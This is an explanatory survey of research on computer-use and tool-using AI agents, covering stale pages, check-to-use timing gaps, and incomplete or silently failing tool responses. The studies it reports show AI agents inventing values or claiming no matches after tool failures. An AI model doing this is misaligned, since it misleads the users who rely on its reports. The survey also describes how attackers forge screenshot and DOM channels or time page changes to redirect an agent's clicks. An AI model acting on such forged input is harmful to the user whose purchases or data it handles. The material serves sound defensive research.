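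Liu, He and colleagues propose a guard outside the agent that uses two checks. One compares the image around the click with stored examples of permitted and restricted controls. The other compares the agent's stated reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. They tested the guard on 1,040 simulated clicks in professional software. In the best version, the image check decides, and the text check can only block clicks that the image check would allow. This version caught 87.4% of wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones. A version that required both checks to match caught 69.9% and allowed 71.5%.

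Neutral buttons such as "Send" look the same whether the action is safe or dangerous. In 20 such scenarios, the text check caught every dangerous action and the image check caught none. A rule that blocks an action only when both checks flag it would have missed them all. To defend against ScreenSwap, the guard also needs a screenshot taken directly from the display, because a screenshot from the compromised software would show the same false button.

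### Why agreement between channels can mislead

Requiring several channels to agree may let an agent avoid choosing between them. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) build such a check. Before an action, separate programs examine the DOM, the text in the screenshot and the accessibility tree. Each issues certificates for the facts that the action depends on, such as whether a button exists and whether its source is trusted. The model's own statements do not count as evidence. For facts about trust, at least one program must report a trusted source and none may report an untrusted one.

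Combining programs can reduce errors because their error rates multiply when the errors are independent. If two programs each independently accept a false fact 10% of the time, both accept it 1% of the time. If their errors share a cause, both can accept it up to 10% of the time, in which case the second program adds nothing.

Agreement does help when an attacker forges only one channel. In 400 attacks on the accessibility-tree program, it accepted the false fact every time, but the full check blocked them all. In a test with 200 constructed tasks, the full check blocked all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 legitimate ones. When the researchers used only one program, 40% of the attacks that relied on false facts succeeded.

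The result changes when an attack reaches two poorly protected channels at once. Zhang, Zheng and Yang forged a trust marker in the accessibility tree and displayed lookalike characters in the screenshot, after switching off the specific protections against both. All 100 attempts passed. With protections on, all 300 coordinated attempts of other kinds failed. Those protections target known tricks, and the researchers do not claim they would stop new ones.

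On an ordinary web page, an attacker can often falsify both the structure and the pixels without special coordination, because the browser draws the screen from the same DOM that supplies the structure. If a dishonest seller writes a false fare in a listing, it appears in the DOM, the accessibility tree and the screenshot. Their agreement shows that the browser displayed the seller's text faithfully, not that the fare is true.

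*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that can pass a check of the screenshot against the DOM. In one, an attacker who controls only an advertisement can make it look like a cookie notice and add supporting text to the DOM, so the check finds a cookie notice in both. In another, small changes to the advertisement's pixels lead the vision model to return a plausible explanation and location, so the screenshot, the DOM and the model's answer all appear legitimate.

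A false claim may be more persuasive when it appears in both the screenshot and the interface text. In *MobileInject*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same malicious content in one or both of these channels, across 108 test cases on an Android emulator. They report that attacks through both channels were more effective than attacks through one, and they used controls to separate this effect from repetition. A single message in an app can produce the effect, because the phone both displays the message and lists it in the interface structure.

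Comparing structure with pixels can reveal a stale capture, an element that is not on the screen or a forgery in one channel. To check the seller's fare, the agent needs a source that the seller can't write to, such as the airline's own booking record. For the same reason, Zhang, Zheng and Yang base trust on the user's instruction, the browser's record of where content came from, and lists of approved sites kept outside the page.

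## Pages that change between the agent's look and its click

An agent can read a page correctly and still do the wrong thing, because the page can change before the agent acts. The check-to-use gap is the time between observing a state and acting on it. Security writers call the flaw TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use").

Most of the gap between look and click is the time the model takes to choose an action. Jiang and colleagues put one reasoning step of a browser agent at 5 to 15 seconds. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* reports an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds over ten tasks. The agent gets no new view of the page until after it clicks, whereas a person keeps watching while deciding and can stop when a pop-up appears.

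Few researchers have studied this kind of race. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists two papers on it, the one by Jiang and colleagues and one on agents that reuse old tool results many steps later.

### When a change matters

Jiang and colleagues write s_c for the state of the system when the agent captures its observation (check time) and s_u for the state when its action reaches the page (use time). Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The flaw occurs when:

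s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The second condition implies the first, because the same action in the same state always has the same target. A ticking clock meets only the first, because it changes the state but not what a click on "Buy" does. The distinction is useful because software can easily detect that something on a page changed, but it is much harder to tell whether the change affects the action.

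In the ticket example, where the user's limit is $600, suppose the timing is as follows:

- At 0 seconds, the agent captures the page, which shows $500.
- At 4 seconds, the page updates the price to $700.
- At 10 seconds, the model finishes planning and the agent clicks "Buy".

Bind has to cover the price as well as the button, because the decision depended on the price. The button stays the same, so there would be no mismatch if Bind covered only the button. With the price included, the action refers to buying at $500 in s_c and at $700 in s_u. In Jiang and colleagues' version of this test, the click leads to a purchase page that doesn't show the new price, so the agent has no later chance to notice the change.

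Operating systems have long had the same problem with files. A program checks that it may open the file with a certain name, but before the program opens it, an attacker makes the name point to a different file. The two standard remedies are to hold on to the file itself instead of its name, or to combine the check and the use in one operation that nothing can interrupt. Browser agents can approximate the first remedy by referring to page elements instead of screen positions, but browsers offer no general equivalent of the second.

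### Layout, data and expiry

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. *Layout changes* alter which elements are on the page or where they are. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area a reader would click. *Data changes* keep the layout but replace a value, such as a price or the number of items in stock. *Expiry* makes a step invalid after a time limit, as with a one-time password. The formula fits expiry less well, since the password and its input box may stay the same. To cover expiry, Bind has to include whether the server will still accept the password.

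The researchers built DynWeb to test agents on these changes. It has nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule, each with an instruction and an automatic test of the outcome. They added five live websites and ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

| Kind of change | Built cases | Live sites | Agent-E, Browser-Use and WebVoyager (element references) | The other seven agents (screen coordinates) |
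|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Subscription pop-up, rotating advertisement, late-loading advertisement | eBay and Amazon carousels | Failed 0 of 5 | Failed 5 of 5 |
| Data | Ticket price, share price, remaining stock, auction bid | Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap, Google Sheets | Failed 7 of 7 | Failed 7 of 7 |
| Expiry | One-time password, CAPTCHA | None | Failed 2 of 2 | Failed 2 of 2 |

The purpose-built pages change at times chosen to create a mismatch, so these results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary browsing. Two of the live cases are also unusually strict. The agent must report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, which updates every few seconds, and it fails if the price is out of date when it reports it. Any agent that takes longer to answer than the price takes to change will fail, whatever its design.

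If an agent always takes longer to plan than a password stays valid, it can get stuck in a loop of submitting an expired password, receiving a new one and starting again. Checking before the click can show the agent that the password has expired, but the agent has to plan faster to log in.

In this research, the attacker controls a website that the agent visits, but not the agent or the browser. An attacker who runs the whole shop has simpler options, such as displaying $500 and charging $700, which no check of the page would prevent. Checks are more useful on honest sites that change often.

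### Why element references resist only layout changes

When an agent clicks by coordinates, the click lands on whatever is at that position at that moment. If the agent uses an element reference instead, the software finds the element even if it has moved. If the element is gone, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else.

How an agent targets its click matters more here than how it observes the page. The agent Midscene reads the page structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed all five layout-change cases. Clicking by element reference doesn't help when a price changes, because the agent still clicks the right button but hasn't seen the new price.

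References can also go wrong when a page keeps an element but replaces its contents. A carousel might put the text and link for advertisement B into the box that held advertisement A, and a reference to the box would still work but would now lead to B. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026), a study of Android agents, describes software that rejects a live reference once a new document has replaced the one the agent read, even if both come from the same site. This doesn't catch changes within a document, which would require the software to track a version of each object.

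*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets an agent combine code, accessibility data and screenshots, with guards for actions on elements and for clicks by coordinates. Just before an action on an element, the software looks the element up again and rejects the action if the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, rather than substituting another with a similar name. Before a click by coordinates, it compares the positions and stacking order of the desktop's windows with those in the last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot.

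The window check catches a dialog that opens as a separate window over the target. It doesn't compare the contents of a web page, so it would miss an advertisement that pushes a button down inside the same browser window. Neither guard checks the price next to the button. The main experiments remove the screenshots, accessibility data and written instructions in turn, but not the guards, so they don't measure how many wrong clicks the guards prevent.

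### Pre-execution validation

Jiang and colleagues propose a broader check, which they call *pre-execution validation*:

1. When the software captures the page, it starts two monitors that are built into browsers. MutationObserver records added or removed elements, changed text and changes to selected attributes. ResizeObserver records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The monitors keep recording while the model plans.
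3. Immediately before the action, the software reads both sets of records.
4. If there are none, it carries out the action.
5. If there are any, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added this check to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. They counted a case as a failure if the mismatch occurred in any of the ten runs. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it.

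They also tried a system prompt that told the model to be careful about page updates, but the agent still failed every case. Warning gpt-5.4 about stale page structure worked better for Zhang and colleagues, but in their case the correct value was already in the model's context. Here, the new price appears after the capture, so the model can't take it into account.

The check adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds, because checking and clicking are separate commands and the browser delivers the monitors' records with a slight delay. When planning takes about 10 seconds, the check makes the gap about 77 times shorter.

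A cancelled action counts as a success in this test, and the researchers don't report how many tasks the agent completed. When a password expires, the check stops the agent from submitting it, but the user still isn't logged in. On Yahoo Finance, a price that changes every few seconds would cause a cancellation almost every time.

### How strong is a result of zero failures?

After ten clean runs, a case's true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If the rate is p, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)^10, which equals 5% when p is about 26%. If the runs were independent and all 14 cases had the same failure rate, the 140 clean runs together would lower the 26% limit to about 2%. But the cases involve different kinds of change, so there is little reason to think their rates are the same.

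Jiang and colleagues ran a larger test of the remaining gap. They assume that planning time is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b seconds, and that the attacker schedules one change to the page. The attack succeeds if the change falls within the remaining gap of w seconds, so the attacker's best chance of success is w/(b − a). With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, this is 0.13/5, or 2.6%.

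The attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page changed at a fixed time of 13 seconds, and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds. These rates of 0.2% and 0.3% are about a tenth of what the formula predicts. The researchers note that real planning times and gaps vary more than the model assumes, but don't explain a difference this large. Even the lower rate would produce about 20 wrong clicks in 10,000 visits.

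In both tests, the attacker had to guess when the agent would click. But a web page can detect the pointer moving over a button, and automation software often moves the pointer there just before it clicks, so an attacker could have the page change at that moment. Neither test included this, so their low rates apply only to changes scheduled in advance.

### Changes that the monitors miss

ResizeObserver reports changes in an element's size, so it records nothing when a button moves down the page without changing size. Jiang and colleagues expect resize records to reveal an overlay, but an overlay that floats above the page can appear without resizing anything beneath it.

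MutationObserver covers part of this gap because it reports an overlay that a script adds as a new element. If the overlay is already in the page but hidden, detection depends on how the script reveals it. The researchers monitor only selected attributes, to avoid alarms about cosmetic changes. The attributes they name include `class` and `hidden` but not `style`, which a script can also use to show or move an element. Unless their full list includes `style`, both monitors could miss such a change.

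The monitors also miss changes in embedded frames from other sites, which include many advertisements and payment forms. They can miss changes to a canvas too, because a script can redraw it without changing the DOM. None of these gaps caused a failure in the 14 cases, but the cases weren't designed to exploit them.

Comparing screenshots detects some of these changes. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* describes a check that takes a new screenshot just before the click. It compares a 160-by-160-pixel square around the target, then the rest of the screen, and also looks for new windows with suspicious titles. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, it stopped all 180 attacks that placed a window on the screen after the first screenshot. It stopped only one of 45 attacks that activated a transparent layer inside the web page, and only because an unrelated animation set it off.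 The paper suggests adding a DOM check for such cases.

Neither method detects a change that happens only on the server. Suppose the airline raises the fare to $700 at 4 seconds but the open page doesn't refresh. The page still shows $500, the screenshots match and the monitors record nothing, so the agent clicks "Buy". In the notation above, the states s_c and s_u differ, but the observations they produce are identical. Only the server can catch this, for example with version-checked writes, where it refuses requests based on outdated data.

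### False alarms on busy pages

Pre-execution validation cancels the action after any recorded change anywhere on the page. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Interruptions could be frequent. Suppose that an advertisement refreshes every 30 seconds, that the agent plans for 10 seconds before each click, and that the timing of the two is unrelated. A refresh will then fall between the look and the click about a third of the time. If a booking takes six clicks, the agent will finish it without an interruption only about 9% of the time. An attacker could also stop the agent altogether by changing something on the page every second.

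*Region4Web* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often pages change. In Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on 137 real websites, it found that the DOM was unchanged in 52.9% of the steps that stayed on the same page. The other 47.1% can't be used to estimate false alarms, because they include changes that the user's own action caused.

The screenshot check had no false alarms in 30 runs without an attack, but those runs were on a quiet Ubuntu desktop. The check cancels the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is about 4,100 pixels, the area of a square 64 pixels wide. An animated advertisement could easily change more pixels than that.

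A narrower check would cause fewer false alarms. For the ticket, the software could look only at the "Buy" button and the price, and go ahead if the price is still at most $600. An increase from $500 to $520 would not stop the purchase, but an increase to $700 would. This comes closer to testing whether Bind has changed, but the software needs a list of the values the decision depended on. If the list includes the fare but not the booking fee, the software will miss an increase in the booking fee.

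*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes Veer, a component for web agents that checks the parts of the page its plan depends on. Before each step, Veer rereads the page, finds its target again and checks that earlier steps have had the effects this step needs. After the step, it compares the result with what it expected and makes a new plan if they differ. If a check needs another model call, the page can change during that call. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* estimates that a check by a language model would add about 5 seconds, nearly as long as the original gap between look and click.

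Jiang and colleagues also suggest having a model judge the result after each action. If the agent opened the wrong advertisement, the model could detect the mistake and the agent could go back. But this check would come too late if the agent had bought a ticket it can't return.

### The revision guard in Nexus

*Nexus* (2026) describes a platform for running agents across cloud servers, computers and phones. The platform gives each stored observation of a browser page a revision number. An action can include the number of the revision it is based on, and the platform rejects the action if a newer revision exists. A refreshing advertisement causes a false alarm only if the platform has stored a new observation in the meantime.

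The developers tested the guard with a page on which option A was selected. After the agent's observation, a separate program changed the selection to B. The agent then pressed "Apply", which would apply B although the agent intended A. They ran each condition twice and later repeated the whole schedule once, with the same results:

| Condition | Result in each round |
|---|---|
| Agent takes a new snapshot and updates its plan | Correct action in 2 of 2 |
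| Platform has a newer snapshot, but the agent cites the old one | Action rejected in 2 of 2 |
| Agent cites no revision | Wrong option applied in 2 of 2 |
| Page changes, but nobody takes a new snapshot | Wrong option applied in 2 of 2 |

Four attempts per condition are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but more runs would be unlikely to change the result in the last row because it follows from the guard's design. The guard compares the agent's revision number with the platform's latest record, not with the page itself. If the price changes to $700 and the platform takes no new snapshot, the observation showing $500 is still the latest revision, so the guard allows the purchase.

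The guard helps when newer information exists but the agent doesn't use it. To also catch a changed price, the software would have to take a new snapshot just before the action.

### Waiting for the page to settle

Some mismatches arise because the agent captures a page that is still loading. Software can avoid these by waiting until the page stops changing. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) record actions in web applications and replay them reliably, using a browser tool that waits for the application's state to settle before it records an observation. They also reset each application before recording and run it on a controlled clock, so less changes on its own than on a live website.

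*Hybrid Computer Use* describes a similar step that an agent can add after an action. The step waits for the interface to change and then stop changing, and it reports an error if nothing changes. When a click opens a menu slowly, this keeps the agent from mistaking the delay for a failed click.

Waiting for the page to settle happens before the capture, so it doesn't change the length of the check-to-use gap. It would help with a late-loading advertisement that moves a button during the first second, but not with a fare that changes after the capture, 4 seconds into planning. Pages with live prices may never settle, so the software needs a limit on how long it waits. If the page shows a one-time password, waiting uses up some of the time the password is valid.

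### What browsers could add

Jiang and colleagues propose two new browser functions that would close the remaining 0.13-second gap. One would briefly freeze a limited area of the page while the agent acts, such as the button and the space around it, and let the rest of the page continue as normal. The software would check the page after the freeze begins and then click, so nothing in that area could change in between. The freeze would have to be short, because holding a page still for 10 seconds of planning would interfere with sites that depend on constant updates.

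The other is an action with a precondition. The agent would send the browser a click along with details that must still match, such as the element's identity, its position or a digest of its attributes (a short code that changes if they do). The browser would check these details and click in one operation. If they no longer matched, it would return an error, and the agent could read the page again.

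For the ticket, the precondition might be that the price still reads "$500". An exact match would also block the purchase if the fare fell to $480. A condition such as "at most $600" would suit the user better, but the browser would then have to find the price on the page and parse it as a number.

Both functions are proposals and would work only inside the browser. If the server has raised the fare but the page still shows $500, a freeze would keep the old price on the page, and that price would satisfy the precondition. The purchase request would have to include the $600 limit, and the server would have to enforce it.

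## Tool responses that are out of date or incomplete

A tool response normally stays unchanged in the agent's context, even after its source has changed. Liu, Fang and Qian call the response stale if reading the source again would return something different. Software can stop a stale response from misleading the model by removing it from the context or correcting it.

### How Concord corrects the context

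Concord, the framework that Liu, Fang and Qian built, keeps a link between each tool result and its source. In their shop example, where the free-shipping threshold changes from 100 to 50 after the agent has read it, Concord would take three steps:

1. **Registration.** When the agent reads the file, Concord records the file's path, its version, the lines the agent read and the place of the result in the context. The version is a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents.
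2. **Invalidation.** When an edit changes the hash, Concord looks up every result that came from the file and checks whether the edit overlaps the lines the agent read. An edit elsewhere in the file leaves the result valid.
3. **Reconciliation.** Concord repairs the result before the model uses it again. It patches a small edit, such as 100 to 50, directly into the old result. After a larger edit, it hides the result from the model and adds a notice that the agent must read the file again.

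With the patched value, the agent should answer that an order of 60 qualifies for free shipping. But Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions that the model based on the old text. If the model has already written "orders under 100 pay for shipping", that statement stays in the context next to the corrected file.

*Token Coherence* (2026) applies a similar idea to several agents that share documents. The method comes from processors, where each core keeps its own copy of shared memory and a write by one core invalidates the other copies. For agents, a central store holds the official version of each document and sends a message when that version changes.

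### The 40-task test

Liu, Fang and Qian tested Concord on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and replaced a fact, such as a date or a name, with a false one. As soon as the agent had read the false version, they restored the original. They counted the agent as having recovered if its final answer matched the original facts.

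| Method | What happens after the file changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | The old result stays in the context | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Alert | The agent gets a notice that the file changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Forced diff | The agent must view the old and new text before it can answer | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
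| Concord | The software patches or hides the old result | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the files never changed, so the questions were not too hard. Across the three models, Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the forced diff, which made agents spend extra steps comparing versions.

The alert helped mainly when the agent acted on it. In the GLM 5.2 runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

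Concord got its perfect score under narrow conditions. The test used only local files, and the researchers staged every change. Even for tasks of this kind, 40 successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. The prototype also detects only edits made through one command, `apply_patch`, so it would miss a shop employee changing the threshold in an ordinary text editor. Watching the whole file system would catch such edits, but if a remote service sends no notifications, the software has to check it repeatedly for changes.

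### How quickly a result goes out of date

Search engines have long had to decide how often to reread pages that change without notice. Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, treated the changes as a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently at a fixed average rate λ. The chance of at least one change within time τ of a reading is then:

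1 − e^(−λτ)

The model described the changes well in data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. For a source that changes once every 10 minutes on average, the chance that a result is out of date is 1.7% after 10 seconds, 9.5% after 1 minute, 39% after 5 minutes and 63% after 10 minutes. The chance is below 100% after 10 minutes because some gaps between changes are longer than average.

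If software rereads a source at regular intervals, its copy is current for a fraction (1 − e^(−r))/r of the time, where r is the average number of changes between readings. For a source that changes once every 10 minutes on average, rereading every 10 minutes gives r = 1, so the copy is current 63% of the time. To reach 80%, the software has to reread about every 4.6 minutes.

The same formula shows the effect of a cache, a saved copy that a service returns to answer faster. Suppose a travel service refreshes its saved fares every 5 minutes, and a fare changes every 10 minutes on average. If the agent calls at a random moment, the fare it receives has a 21% chance of already being out of date. The time τ should therefore be measured from when the service copied the fare, not from when the agent received it.

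Software sometimes gets a hint that a source has changed, such as a notice that something in a folder is different. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) adds these unreliable hints to the model. Each hint lowers the chance that the copy is current as much as a certain amount of extra time would, so software can account for the hint by adding that time to the copy's age.

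### When a reread is worth its cost

A reread costs tokens, time and sometimes a fee. Let c be this cost, L the loss if the agent takes the wrong action, and q the chance that a change in the source would make the planned action wrong. If the agent acts immediately after rereading, the reread removes nearly all the risk from stale data. It is worth its cost when:

qL(1 − e^(−λτ)) > c

Solving for τ gives the age at which the agent should read again:

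τ > −(1/λ) ln(1 − c/(qL))

If c is at least as large as qL, a reread is never worth it.

Suppose the fare changes every 10 minutes on average, one change in five pushes it over the user's limit, and buying over the limit costs the user $100. The expected loss per change, qL, is then $20. If a reread costs 10 cents, it is worthwhile once the agent's last reading is 3 seconds old. A browser agent takes 5 to 15 seconds to plan a step, so it should always reread the fare before buying. If qL is only 50 cents, the threshold rises to 2.2 minutes.

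The calculation changes if the model needs time to think about the new result. If it takes a further w seconds, the condition becomes:

qL(e^(−λw) − e^(−λτ)) > c

Rereading a fare that is 10 seconds old doesn't help if the model then takes 10 seconds to consider the new one, because the agent will again act on a fare that is 10 seconds old. Rereading helps much more if ordinary code compares the new fare with the limit and, if it is low enough, buys at once.

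The rate λ also varies over the week. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a finding by Brewington and Cybenko that people modify most web pages during US working hours. An average over the whole week would therefore be too low for a Tuesday afternoon and too high for a Sunday.

The model fails when an attacker chooses the timing. An attacker can leave a file untouched for months, so that its estimated λ is close to zero, and then change it just after the agent reads it. The formula would put the risk near zero even though a change is certain. Rereading sooner doesn't help if the attacker can also see the second reading and change the file after it. The agent needs a way to check the value and act on it in a single operation.

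### Calls that depend on earlier calls

An agent often bases a tool call on what an earlier call returned, as when it finds a free slot in a calendar and then books a meeting in it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied the time between such calls in AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. Of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, 66 were suitable because they need at least two calls and are not prompt-injection tests. In 56 of these, a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier call read it.

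The researchers tried three defences with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of calls, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the gaps in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two calls into one tool, so that the model didn't have to think between them, cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

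With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why 12% is so much lower than the share of plans that had a gap (55 of 66), so it is unclear how much the combination helps. They also staged no attacks, so the study shows where gaps occur but not how often someone could exploit them.

The combined tool gives the clearest improvement, but it works only when code can make the decision between the two calls. For example, code can check that a fare is at most $600 before buying a ticket, but it can't easily choose a hotel based on whether its reviews sound sincere. The combined tool also leaves a short gap between the check and the purchase, unless the service itself checks the condition as part of the purchase.

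### Writes that require the latest version

Many services can refuse a change that is based on an old reading. The service gives each item a version, and the agent sends that version back with its change. If the item has changed since, the versions differ and the service rejects the request. HTTP has a standard way to do this. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, explain that these checks prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client overwrites another's work.

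An agent can't assume that a server checks versions. The current HTTP standard says that a server "MUST" evaluate the condition a client sends in the If-Match header. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Mike Kistler asked whether this requirement applies only to servers that choose to support the header, and Thomson (2025) agreed that it does. A server that ignores the header accepts a change based on an outdated version and reports success. A developer can test for this by sending a harmless change with a deliberately wrong version, which a server that checks versions will reject.

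Checking only the item that the agent changes may not be enough. Suppose an agent reads that the shop's free-shipping threshold is 100 and starts writing a banner saying "Free shipping from 100". Another agent then lowers the threshold to 50. Nobody else has changed the banner file, so a version check on that file passes and the shop publishes the wrong offer.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system for coding agents that share a workspace. STORM gives every file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. It accepts a change only if every file the agent has read is still at the recorded version. Otherwise it rejects the change and returns the current content of the target file and a list of the other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the target file for the rejected agent, so that two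 agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

On Commit0-Lite, where agents write missing code for 16 software projects and automatic tests check the result, STORM with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of the tests per project. The average was 63.8% when each agent worked on a separate copy and the system merged the copies at the end, and 65.4% when only the prompt told agents to keep to their own files. STORM's agents also left comments explaining their changes, so the version check may not account for the whole difference. With the other two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a single agent did slightly better than STORM on this measure.

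A version check protects only changes to files. If a customer asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent replies without changing a file, so STORM has nothing to reject. Concord could prevent a wrong reply because it corrects what the model reads.

### Responses cut short on the way to the model

A response can also be current but incomplete. The service may limit the number of rows it returns, a wrapper (code that connects the service to the agent) may leave out fields, and the agent's software may cut long text to save tokens.

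*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) studied a deployed system that cut tool results to their first 6,000 characters. Over 720 runs, the system cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut broke the data's structure. Whether the model saw a field depended on the field's position. In 742 calls with cut results, one field reached the model 4.7% of the time and another 99.3%. A cutting rule that took account of rows kept every field, however long the result was.

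When a tool returns only part of a long response, agents rarely request the rest. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor to seven online services. In those logs, no agent requested the next part of a response that was too long to return at once.

Agents may still try a narrower search, especially if the notice about the cut helps them do so. *TurnCost* (2026) found that 76.9% of next actions narrowed the query when the cut came with guidance, compared with 44.0% when it didn't. A narrower query is a good way to find a particular file, but it doesn't help an agent that has to count all the matches or show that there are none.

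### Partial results that look complete

The wording of a response can hide that something is missing. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive whose date search fetched at most 20 documents. The code that wrote the response for the model counted only those, so the response to a search for 1920 began "Found 20 document(s)" although the archive held 4,772. For 90 different years, the archive held more matches than one search could return. Another tool in the archive searched only the first million characters of each field, so it could report that a phrase was absent when the phrase appeared later in the text.

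Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, tested 15 scientific databases that agents can reach through a platform called ToolUniverse. They confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. In each failure, the call appeared to work, but the response was incomplete or misleading and the agent got no warning. They traced 52 failures to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to ToolUniverse's wrappers. They chose these databases and cases because the documentation suggested problems, so the counts don't measure how common such failures are.

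The EMDB database holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. In another case, the agent treated the first page of a European register of clinical trials as the complete list. The wrapper for a database of bacterial and viral genomes left out the quality scores, so the agent couldn't tell a good genome from a poor one. Singh and colleagues also observed that the agent usually told the user about an obvious error, such as a failed login, but often didn't mention that results might be cut short.

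Permissions can also make a response incomplete. If an agent uses an employee's account that can open only 3 of a customer's 40 invoices, a service may return those 3 without mentioning the others. If the agent adds them up and reports the result as the customer's total, it will be wrong because it leaves out 37 invoices.

### Why "no results" doesn't mean "none exist"

An empty list can mean that nothing matches, or that the service failed to interpret the request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four calls to a commercial service that searches for people by job level and company size. Every call returned HTTP status 200, the code for success.

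| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Not specified | 160,884 |

The service recognises `vp` but not `vice_president`, so the second call returned an empty list, as if there were no vice presidents at companies of that size. The third call used a hyphen instead of the expected comma, so the service ignored the size filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. This mistake is harder to notice than an empty list because the number is plausible.

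Li, Guo and colleagues sent deliberately altered requests to services from 27 companies. When the permitted values were in a form software could check, all 111 invalid requests produced an error. When the values appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 requests failed without an error. The researchers are affiliated with Monid. They reached the services through its platform, and its software raised 110 of the 111 errors. The test covered only cheap, read-only services on that platform, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

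The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks with these services. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with an empty result. It tried another value in 11 of those runs but never found the right one. It told the user there were no matches in 41% of the 94 runs and invented a figure in 12%. One description gave only one example of a permitted value, and the models chose an invalid value in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the full list of permitted values to the tool's definition, the models chose an invalid value in none of 89 attempts.

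The chance that a record exists after a search returns nothing depends on how often the tool misses existing records and how likely the record was to exist before the search. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a customer has an order, and the tool misses an existing order 10% of the time. The tool will return an empty list in 19% of such searches, 9% because it missed an order and 10% because there is none. After an empty result, there is still a 47% chance (9/19) that the order exists.

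The agent can test the tool by using the same filter to search for a record it knows exists. If this also returns nothing, the problem is in the search. Repeating the search without the filter also helps, as long as the agent doesn't present the larger result as filtered. One model in the study removed a filter after an empty result and received 42,619,384 unfiltered records.

### What agents report when a tool returns nothing usable

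*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent tells the user when a tool response doesn't contain the answer. Sethi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, from fictional company systems, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool response didn't support, or refused for an invented reason.

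| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error status (server error or timeout) | 0% |
| Success, but the text ended before the value | 3.5% |
| Success, but no data | 8.1% |
| Success, but the needed field was missing | 14.0% |
| Success, but the information was outdated or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Success, but the value was garbled | 23.3% |
| Success, but "[REDACTED]" replaced the value | 45.3% |

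Each percentage is based on 86 questions, or 86 for each of the two kinds of error. The highest figures may overstate the harm, because an answer such as "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts as dishonest, although few users would mistake it for a real balance.

When the prompt required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. This works if the model can tell from the response that something went wrong. It would probably help less with the search for vice presidents, where zero looks like a valid count. The difficulty of recognizing such failures may also be why false claims were more common after empty results in the *SilentProbe* study than in this one.

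### Why a success message doesn't prove the effect

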